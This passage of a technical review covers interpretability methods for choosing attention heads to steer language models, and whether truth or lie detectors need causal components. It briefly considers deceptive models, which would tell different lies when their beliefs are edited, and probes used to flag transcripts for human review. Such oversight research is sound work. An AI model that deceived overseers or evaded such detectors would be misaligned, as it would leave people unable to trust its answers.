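Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, kept ITI's edit but changed how to choose the heads. They worked with mathematics problems and a prompt that asks for the answer without an explanation. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model once on each training problem, grade its answer, and store every head's output at the last token of the prompt.
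2. For each head $h$, compute ITI's unit vector $\theta_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, using correctly and wrongly answered problems in place of true and false answers.
3. Convert this into what the head would add to the residual stream per unit of steering strength, $\delta_h = W_h\sigma_h\theta_h$.
4. Count how often each token comes first in correct answers ($p_+$) and in wrong ones ($p_-$). With $W_U$ as the matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into logits, the target direction is $u = W_U^\top(p_+ - p_-)$.
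5. Score each head by the inner product $s_h = u \cdot \delta_h$ and steer the eight heads with the highest scores.

The score adds up the head's direct effect on every token's logit, weighted by how much more often that token begins a correct answer than a wrong one. Suppose "To" begins 60 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, while a dollar sign begins 10 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. A head that raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.3 scores 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.32. A head that changes neither logit gets a score of zero, even if a probe on it is perfectly accurate.

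This only estimates the effect, because it leaves out the later layers and the final rescaling. Since the estimate isn't reliable for comparing heads at different depths, Dutta and colleagues restricted the choice to a band of late layers. They chose the band and the steering strength by testing them on 300 separate problems, so the selection also used real interventions. Heads in the first two thirds of the network scored close to zero, which Dutta and colleagues interpret as contributing little to the output. But an early head can have a large effect through later heads, and the score leaves out this indirect effect.

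These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Probe-selected heads (ITI) | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

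Some of these figures are inconsistent within the paper. In the text, Llama falls from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on MATH-500 under ITI, rather than from 42.4. The abstract gives the average gain on GSM8K as 16 points, but the three gains in the table average 23.

The comparison with ITI probably exaggerates the value of the new ranking. ITI's heads could come from any layer, whereas COMPASS used only layers that had already done well on the development problems. Dutta and colleagues also tried ITI only at strengths between 8 and 32, so some of its losses may come from steering too strongly. A fairer test on MATH-500 steered eight random heads from the same layers at the same strength. Llama solved 41.1 per cent of the problems with the random heads, 45.0 per cent with the selected heads and 40.8 per cent without steering, so the ranking gained about 20 problems out of 500. Steering the selected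 heads in a random direction gave 39.7 per cent.

### Heads that make the model show its working

In these experiments, correct answers often began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. One problem asks how much milk Mary collects from 30 sheep when half give 1 kg and the rest 2 kg. Llama answered 15 kg without steering. With steering, it began "To find the total milk collected", worked out each half and reached the correct answer of 45 kg.

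The selected heads thus seem to make the model derive an answer even when it is prompted for only the answer. This leads to more correct answers, but Dutta and colleagues don't show that the heads represent truth. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the direction can't record whether a particular answer is true. It might reflect how easy the problem is or how likely the model is to start a derivation.

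The other results fit this reading. An ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 83.4 per cent, almost exactly what steering achieved. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy from 82.9 to 46.8 per cent, well below the unsteered 65.0 in that experiment, as expected if the reversed push suppressed derivations the model would otherwise have written. Directions and heads chosen on GSM8K also raised accuracy from 60.4 to 71.1 per cent on altered versions of its problems, where writing out the steps should also help.

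The obvious control would be to force each answer to begin with "To" without changing the activations. Kazei's experiment on refusals included a similar control, and forcing the opening worked as well as steering.

By contrast, when Nwadike and colleagues chose heads by how far their average activations separated correct from incorrect reasoning in an arithmetic game, steering those heads worked no better than steering random ones. Neither adding nor subtracting the direction was consistently better. Their model already writes out its search on every problem, so steering could not make it start doing so.

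### The same direction at differently chosen heads

A cleaner comparison of the two ways of choosing heads comes from computer security. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, collected pairs of safe and vulnerable programs written by Llama-3.1-8B. For each of five types of vulnerability, they shortlisted the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. They then zeroed each head in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed:

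$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{average}\left[(L_{\mathrm{safe}} - L_{\mathrm{vuln}})_{h \leftarrow 0} - (L_{\mathrm{safe}} - L_{\mathrm{vuln}})\right]$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood per token.

Within the shortlist, probe rank had almost no correlation with this effect (at most 0.072 in absolute value). The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the vulnerability. Probe accuracy may still be useful across all 1,024 heads, because the shortlist covers only the upper part of the accuracy range. For path traversal, no head reached a probe accuracy of 65 per cent, so the ranking there may be mostly noise.

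Yan and Yao then steered with the difference of means at the top heads of each ranking. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage that did what the task required:

| Vulnerability | Unsteered | Heads ranked by probe | Heads ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
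| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

Heads ranked by effect left fewer vulnerable programs than probe-ranked heads for all five vulnerabilities, but they also left fewer working programs for four of the five. On Yan and Yao's combined score, the working share multiplied by the safe share, the probe-ranked heads scored higher on three of the five. The effect ranking measured each head's effect on vulnerability but not on correctness, so it did not protect working code. Adding a separate direction for correct code, at heads chosen for their effect on correctness, recovered much of the loss in working programs. For deserialization, this left 0 per cent of programs vulnerable and 94.1 per cent working.

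The numbers are rough because each row is based on 51 to 70 questions, and Yan and Yao picked the best settings for each method on those same questions. The settings also differ between methods. For example, the probe-ranked heads received half the steering strength for cross-site scripting.

### Path patching as a selector

An earlier method, Sparse Activation Control, selects heads by path patching. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024) pair each question with a minimally changed one that should produce the opposite response, such as "How to kill a python process" and "How to stop a python process". They freeze every component at its value on the first question, replace one head's output with its value on the second, and record the change in the output logits. Repeating this for each head takes up most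 of the method's computation. Because they freeze the rest of the network, the test, much like the COMPASS score, measures a head's direct effect and misses its effects through other components.

They compared three ways of choosing heads in Llama-2-13B-Chat:

| Heads | Corrects a false premise | Declines to state a preference | Answers a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67.0% |
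| Most accurate classifiers | 82.3% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Random | 84.7% | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Path patching | 85.2% | 62.5% | 96.0% |

Xiao and colleagues report that random heads have almost no effect. That is true of the last two columns. In the first, which is the only one about facts, random heads gained eight points and fell short of path patching by a single question out of 209. (Their main results give path patching 89.5 per cent on this task, without an explanation for the difference.)

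The two columns where causal selection clearly did better both depend on searching the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". In the successful cases on preferences, the model often began by apologising that it could not give a one-word answer. Causal selection had again found heads that control how a reply opens.

The choice of effect measure therefore matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ranks heads by how much zeroing each one changes the model's uncertainty during fact-checking, averaged over 300 examples. The ranking ignores the sign of the change, so heads that make the model more certain can rank as high as heads that make it less certain, and neither kind necessarily makes the model more accurate.

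### Training a direction on intervention outcomes

Ranking works when the candidates already exist. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which instead uses the results of interventions to find a direction. The method starts with pairs of inputs and a hypothesis about what should happen when the model processes one input with a piece of information taken from the other.

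For truth, the base input might be "Paris is in Spain" and the source "Paris is in France", each followed by a request for a verdict. The intervention is the single-direction patch described earlier, which copies the source's coordinate along a unit vector $a$ and so turns the base activation $b$ into $b'$. If $a$ carries the truth of the statement, the model should now answer "True". Training freezes the model and adjusts $a$ by gradient descent to minimise the average of

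$$-\log P(\text{the answer the hypothesis predicts} \mid b')$$

A probe only has to predict the label from $b$. Interventions, by contrast, are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

The method can also learn several perpendicular directions at once. Its original form learned a rotation of the whole activation space, which is a matrix of nearly 17 million entries for a vector of 4,096 numbers. *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the few directions that the intervention uses, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many to use. A simpler way to use intervention outcomes is to choose a probe's regularization penalty by the probe's intervention loss, as Emneby and colleagues did with ridge regression.

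One weakness of training on outcomes for truth detection is that somebody has to supply a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) take their hypotheses from earlier work that had verified how models solve particular tasks. For example, deciding whether an item's price lies between two bounds breaks down into two comparisons. They had only a very incomplete account of how models answer MMLU questions, which cover many subjects, and nobody has a good account of how a model judges truth in general.

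The other weakness is that the training rewards any direction that produces the right output. This kind of training produced the direction in GPT-2 Small that worked through an otherwise unused path. A high score on new pairs from the same template doesn't rule out such a direction, because the same unused path may be available on every pair.

The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained interventions to exchange the carried digit between two addition problems. On held-out problems, the model gave the exact predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for another. The rates on the problems used for tuning were similarly low (3.1 and 9.4 per cent), so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. Either the model doesn't store the carry in the form the method assumes, or the training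 didn't find it.

### Gradients and sets that work together

Measuring every component separately is expensive. A gradient gives an approximate effect for all of them at once. If a component's activation is $o$ and the researcher would change it to $\tilde{o}$, the estimated change in the output measure $F$ is

$$\Delta F \approx (\tilde{o} - o) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial o}$$

For 1,024 heads and one pair of inputs, the gradient approximation takes two forward runs and one backward pass, while patching takes 1,024 modified runs. The approximation holds for small changes. It can also produce a very different list from a probe. In Tiwari and colleagues' work, the top features by gradient and by alignment had only about 12 per cent in common.

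Gradients fail in the same way as single ablations when components back each other up. If $F = \min(A + B, 1)$ and $A = B = 1$, the gradient with respect to either component is zero, since a small reduction in one leaves the sum above 1.

One solution is to search for sets directly, but there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 heads out of 1,024. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, make the problem continuous. They give each component a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and mix its normal output with its output $h'_i$ from a run on a changed prompt:

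$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i h'_i$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the input it receives during the intervention and $f_i$ is its normal computation. Gradient descent then raises the joint effect $\ell$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The second term keeps the set small. The third is zero when a weight is 0 or 1 and largest at ½, so it pushes each component fully into or out of the set. Both penalties grow during training, and the search stops once few enough weights exceed ½.

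Most of the tests concern gender bias. Selecting a tenth of GPT2-medium's heads by ranking them individually gave a joint effect of 0.191 in 2.8 minutes. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, reached 0.208 but took almost six hours to build its largest set. The continuous search reached 0.203 in 1.6 minutes. Individual ranking was therefore only slightly worse in that model, but it was much worse than the continuous search in Llama-3.2-1B on another bias dataset (0.279 against 0.752). On the first dataset, however, individual ranking did better than the continuous search for Llama-3.2-1B at the same set size (0.450 against 0.366).

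Comparing different kinds of component by effect is also difficult. When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons in one pool, the search selected almost only neurons, which were far more numerous and had a stronger combined effect. They had to treat each layer's neurons as one component to get a mix of both.

### Predicting which sparse features can steer

Researchers could skip many of these runs if they knew in advance which components respond to steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the geometry of a sparse autoencoder predicts this. For each feature, they found the smallest strength $\alpha^*$ at which steering raised a model's refusal rate by 10 points. They compared $\alpha^*$ with the feature's neighbour density, which is its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest features and can be computed without running the model.

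Features with many close neighbours needed less steering strength. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that adding $\alpha v$ also pushes a neighbour with cosine $c$ by about $\alpha c$, so when a feature is surrounded by refusal features, they add to the effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of features that responded easily were about 3.4 times as well aligned with the refusal direction as the neighbours of features that did not.

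The prediction is too weak to replace intervention. The rank correlation between density and $\alpha^*$ was −0.55 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, but −0.29 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and near zero at a deeper one. It was about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that could steer. Geometry separated easy features from hard ones with some success (AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.82) but barely predicted the strength itself.

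The features had also passed two filters, one for being active on safety-related prompts and one for having some effect on the output, so the result doesn't apply to features in general. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal and did not measure side effects. For truth, a crowded feature could be a worse choice, because pushing it also moves its neighbours.

### An order of work

Ranking by effect and ranking by correlation fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses nearly the following order, although its subject is how a model weighs evidence, not truth detection.

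1. **Decorrelate the data.** Truth should vary independently of negation, length, likelihood and compliance, and also of the form of the answer. If true answers begin with "To" and false ones with a dollar sign, a causal ranking will find heads that control those tokens. Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave a model 16 reports about which of two states holds, balanced the words used, and asked each question in both directions, so that a tendency to answer "yes" could not raise accuracy.

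2. **Shortlist by correlation.** A regularised probe or a difference of means can remove most candidates cheaply. Keeping 256 of 1,024 heads, for example, saves three quarters of the modified runs. The shortlist should be generous and include some components with high gradient estimates, since those that matter can be hard to read. Yan and Yao's near-zero correlations are also a reason to test a random sample from outside the shortlist.

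3. **Intervene, with matched controls.** The next step is to test the shortlisted components singly and then in sets. Li, Khargonekar and Shen add heads greedily and score each set on two tests. If the model's response to a change in the evidence is 2 and ablating the set reduces it to 0.5, the set scores 0.75 for removal. If patching the set from the opposite condition changes the output by 3 instead of 2, it scores only 0.5 for recovery, because overshooting counts as an error. The controls are random sets matched by size and layer, with the same tuning or training as the chosen set. For truth, right answers, wrong answers and refusals need separate counts, and a run with a forced opening would expose levers on format.

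4. **Freeze the choice and change the task.** In Pythia-410M, ablating eight heads chosen only on sequences of symbols lowered accuracy on the written reports by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers. Heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen acknowledge that the last result doesn't distinguish heads that process evidence from heads that write "yes" or "no". Another of their experiments suggests that the answer words matter. When the answers were changed to "cat" and "dog", heads chosen with the original pair of answer words removed 38 per cent of the response, while heads chosen for the new pair removed 64 per cent. An equivalent test for truth would keep the selected components fixed and replace "True" and "False" with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt.

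## Must a truth detector be built on causal components?

A truth detector only reads a model's activations, whereas steering changes them, so it is less clear why a component's effects should matter for detection. There are good arguments for and against requiring causal components, and much of the disagreement comes from treating two causal questions as one.

### The thermometer argument

A truth detector needs a score that correlates with truth on the inputs where it runs, whether or not the model uses the activations behind that score. Doctors similarly trust a thermometer because its reading rises and falls with body temperature, even though cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure a fever.

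A truth detector needs information but not representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses the example of a thermometer to distinguish the two. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, while a representation is meant to stand for something and can therefore be wrong.

Requiring causal effects could even lead to worse detectors. Suppose 100 neurons each carry a weak, independent signal, with averages for true and false answers only 0.3 standard deviations apart. A single neuron has an AUROC of 0.58, but the sum of all 100 reaches 0.98. Ablating any one of them would hardly change the sum and might have no measurable effect on the answers. A researcher who kept only neurons with large individual effects would therefore discard the neurons that make up the detector. The medical neurons described earlier, which detected errors but gave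 no significant advantage in steering, may be an example.

Many detectors are judged only by how well they detect. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary logistic probes at the last token of the exact answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probes for Llama-3-8B had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.89, while asking the model whether its own answer was true gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. Someone choosing a detector for similar questions can use these results to decide, without intervening on the model. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found is also useful for detection because it detects several kinds of falsehood, although steering along it didn't help.

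### When the correlate and the behaviour separate

The thermometer argument holds only if the correlation lasts. There is good reason to expect this of a thermometer, because heat expands the liquid inside it whoever the patient is, but often the only reason to expect it of a probe is the training data. If the model doesn't use a component, a new prompt format or further training can change the component without changing the model's answers, or the reverse. This is less likely for a component the model relies on, because a change in the component would also change the answers.

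Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They used five tasks, including the price comparison mentioned earlier, for which previous work had at least partly identified the intermediate values that the model computes. They trained the same kind of correctness probe on different parts of the residual stream, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency sign, the language or the wording of the prompt. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five tasks and over ten such changes:

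| Where the probe reads | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Directions outside the causal variable | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Causal variable | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On two of the tasks, the last token and the causal variable gave almost identical scores, presumably because the variable is located at that token. On the other three, the causal variable scored 0.92 and the last token 0.89 on the original inputs, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 on the changed ones. Testing only on the original inputs would have given little reason to prefer the causal variable.

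Reading a causal component was no guarantee, though. When the currency format changed, the model's accuracy on the price task fell only from 96 to 91 per cent, but the probe on the causal variable fell from 0.955 to 0.693. A method called counterfactual simulation did better, falling from 0.907 to 0.856. It copies the causal variable's value from the new question into $k$ questions that the model answers correctly, and scores the new question by

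$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{the patched answer to question } i \text{ is the one the mechanism predicts}]$$

If the model has correctly worked out whether the price exceeds the lower bound, that result should also produce the predicted answers to the other questions. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changed sets.

The method requires extra runs for every answer and a known mechanism. On the original MMLU questions, where the mechanism is mostly unknown, it scored 0.785, below the 0.810 of the model's own output probabilities. The changes tested were also things like typos and paraphrases, and didn't include a model that had started to deceive. The results support reading the values from which the model computes its answer, but they don't show that a detector needs a general truth direction that can steer the model.

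### What causes the signal, and what the signal causes

A thermometer can detect a fever without affecting it because the fever raises the reading. Dipping the thermometer in hot tea also raises the reading, even if nobody has a fever. So the thermometer argument is right that a detector's signal needn't have effects, but the signal does need to be caused by what the detector is meant to detect.

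Researchers test these two links with different experiments. To learn what causes a signal, they change something earlier in the model or in the prompt and measure how the probe's score changes. To learn what the signal causes, they change the component itself and see how the model's answers change. Most ablation and steering experiments on truth are of the second kind, so they can't show why the component was active.

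For detection, knowing what causes a component's signal is usually more useful than knowing what the component affects. Ablating the head discussed earlier, which is active when a person's name is common, changes no answers, but we learn little from this about how well the head will work as a detector. We learn much more from knowing that it responds to familiarity, because we can then predict that the detector will miss confident errors about famous people.

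### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

Luo and colleagues investigated the causes of a truth signal in 12 models. They marked the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and those of the answer, such as "Columbia". For a probe at layer $k$, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words in layers 1 to $k$, a method called attention knockout.

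If the probe's prediction changed, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. The probe's probabilities changed a lot in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. Some of that contrast follows from the definition, since the cases were grouped by whether the prediction flipped. But blocking random words in the question had a negligible effect, so the key words do matter.

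Luo and colleagues applied the same grouping to two new interventions. In token patching, they took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with the subject of another question. The probe's prediction flipped far more often in question-anchored cases. They also removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, which again changed the probe's output mainly in question-anchored cases.

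The token patching result is a bigger problem for the detector than Luo and colleagues suggest. Once the question is about a different state, "Columbia" is usually wrong, so a detector of correct answers should change its output. In answer-anchored cases, it often didn't. The probe seems to have been scoring the answer largely independently of the question.

This is sometimes reasonable. One example answer goes on to say that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, so it contains the whole claim and the question adds little. But when the answer is a bare name, the probe can only be responding to something like how familiar or plausible the name is. Answer-anchored cases tended to involve less popular subjects, and the model answered them less accurately. A detector is particularly needed in these cases, but its signal seems to have the least to do with the question there.

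Knowing the causes of the signal also helped to improve detection. A further probe could tell the two kinds of case apart, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models reported in the main text. Luo and colleagues used its output $\pi$, the estimated probability that a case is question-anchored, to combine two specialised detectors:

$$p = \pi\,p_Q + (1-\pi)\,p_A$$

For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.746, while combining two ordinary probes gave 0.712. Another method, which strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question while the detector runs, reached 0.791, but it also trains extra parameters, which could account for some of the gain. Neither method required evidence that the model uses the signal when it writes an answer.

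### Patching a probe for whether the model knows the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a confidence signal comes from the same parts of the model as the answer. Their probe reads the last layer at the end of a question, before the model answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were correct.

They then zeroed the embeddings of the question's subject, such as "Google Street View", and restored one internal state at a time from the normal run. For each restored state they recorded the probability $m$ of the correct first token and the probe's output $p$. If answer and confidence come from the same components, both should recover by the same proportion:

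$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{restored}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}} - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{p_{\mathrm{clean}} - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose corrupting the question lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.2 and $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring some state brings $p$ halfway back, to 0.6, then $m$ should also return halfway, to 0.5. Across eight models and a sample of 100 questions, this prediction usually explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in $m$.

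Zero ablation gave weaker agreement. When Teplica and colleagues removed one attention or MLP layer at a time, the change in the probe's output explained a median of 33 per cent of the variance in accuracy. The fit was still better than with randomly shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset ($p < 0.05$). They also removed layers at random, each with a probability of 0.2, and used regression to estimate every layer's contributions to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of contributions correlated more than expected by chance in all but one case.

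Teplica and colleagues conclude that the probe draws on the question-answering process, not a separate calculation of uncertainty. The design makes some of this agreement inevitable, because the probe reads the same final vector from which the model computes the first token of its answer. Restoring that vector restores both $m$ and $p$ completely, and restoring a last-layer vector at any earlier position restores neither. These points fit the prediction whatever happens elsewhere in the network. Zeroing an early or late MLP layer can also damage the model's language in general, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge, which would lower accuracy and disturb the probe together.

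In one exception, restoring the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View raised the probe's confidence but pushed the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. Such exceptions were common when the answer appeared in the question. The patching analysis also left out questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was almost no probability to restore. That exclusion makes sense for the method, but it removes the confident errors that are most important for a detector to catch.

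None of these interventions shows whether the model uses the probe's direction. Testing that would require changing the direction and seeing, for example, whether the model admits ignorance more often.

### When a signal counts as a belief

A detector of lies, unlike a detector of false answers, has to read something that counts as a belief. On most philosophical accounts, a state must do more than carry information to be a belief.

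Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first. Harding counts the information as used if the system would perform its task less well after an intervention that reduced the information and left the activations otherwise unchanged.

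The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding's solution is to consider every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. An intervention $a$ on an activation $h$ counts as removing information only if, for every such probe $g$,

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's output, a measure of its uncertainty. If a probe gives "true" a probability of 0.9, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the intervention leaves it at 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. With Tucker and colleagues' duplicated vector, projecting out one copy would fail this condition, because a probe on the other copy would remain as certain as before.

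Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply similar ideas to truth. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across rephrasing, negation and combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
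- **Use:** the model relies on it, in a role appropriate to belief, to determine its output.

Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher edits the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. The expected effect of editing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs differ. A deceptive model whose belief changed would tell a different lie, so a model may use a representation even if editing it doesn't produce more truthful answers.

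In Yetman's related example, someone who lines up the compass on the map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Yetman therefore ties representation to robust behaviour rather than to success.

Herrmann and Levinstein count Marks and Tegmark's experiment on "true" and "false" verdicts as evidence of use. But the direction for likely text had a similar effect, which suggests that this test is too easy. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples would be harder to pass. A model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to carry in the rain. The researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model used that belief, it should now choose the newspaper. The task doesn't involve a verdict, so a direction that merely promotes agreement shouldn't produce this change. The test would still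 need a control with random pushes.

### Predictive or not, causal or not

Prediction and causal effect can occur in any combination, and each combination has its own uses:

| | Changing it changes the answers | No clear effect found |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts truth or correctness** | Marks and Tegmark's difference of means for cities: detecting false statements, shifting verdicts | The medical neurons in Llama-3.1-8B: detecting errors on similar questions |
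| **Predicts it poorly or not at all** | Some early-layer variables in Huang and colleagues' tasks: explaining how the model reaches an answer, changing that answer | Low-variance directions in Emneby and colleagues' birth-year experiment: control comparisons |

The early-layer variables show why a causal test alone is a poor way to choose a detector. Among the candidates Huang and colleagues tested, those with larger causal effects generally predicted correctness better. But some early representations had strong effects and still predicted it weakly, probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, if a model always represents the lower price limit correctly and makes its mistakes later, that representation won't help detect errors, even though the answer depends on it.

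Components in the bottom right cell can look important by accident. Emneby and colleagues propose three signs that a direction in sampled data is of this kind: its covariance with the target is no larger than sampling error would produce, the covariance doesn't reappear in a separate sample, and swapping the direction's value between inputs doesn't change the output as it should. They report that the unpenalised probe put most of its weight on directions with these signs. The same checks would work for truth detection.

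The right-hand column is labeled "no clear effect found" because an experiment can miss a component's effect, especially when the model has copies of the same information elsewhere. A component's row can also depend on the data. For example, the direction that tracks likely text changes rows when the true statements are the improbable ones.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels taken from the theory of causation. Associations come from observing the model, interventional evidence from changing it, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next. Applied to truth detection, this gives different requirements for different claims:

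| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score detects false answers | Performance on inputs like those in use, including cases where truth and likely confounds separate |
| The score is high because of something in the question | Changes to the question or earlier components, with the probe's output measured |
| The component helps produce the answer | Ablation or patching of the component, with matched controls |
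| Changing the component makes answers more accurate | Interventions that count corrected and spoiled answers separately, and check for side effects |
| The component holds the model's belief | Accuracy, coherence and uniformity, plus interventions that change behaviour in line with the supposed belief |

Only the claim about detection can be supported without interventions, and it is also the narrowest. Testing a detector on trivia questions shows only how well it works on trivia questions. If users have no examples of the behaviour they fear, they can't test the detector on it, but knowing what causes the signal gives them some basis for guessing whether the detector will still work.

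To accuse a model of lying in a particular transcript, one has to know that the probe's score reflects a belief and that the model held that belief on that occasion. An AUROC of 0.99 doesn't establish either, because it is an average over many answers and would be the same if the probe detected something that merely accompanies lying. Such a probe may still be good enough for deciding which transcripts a person should read.
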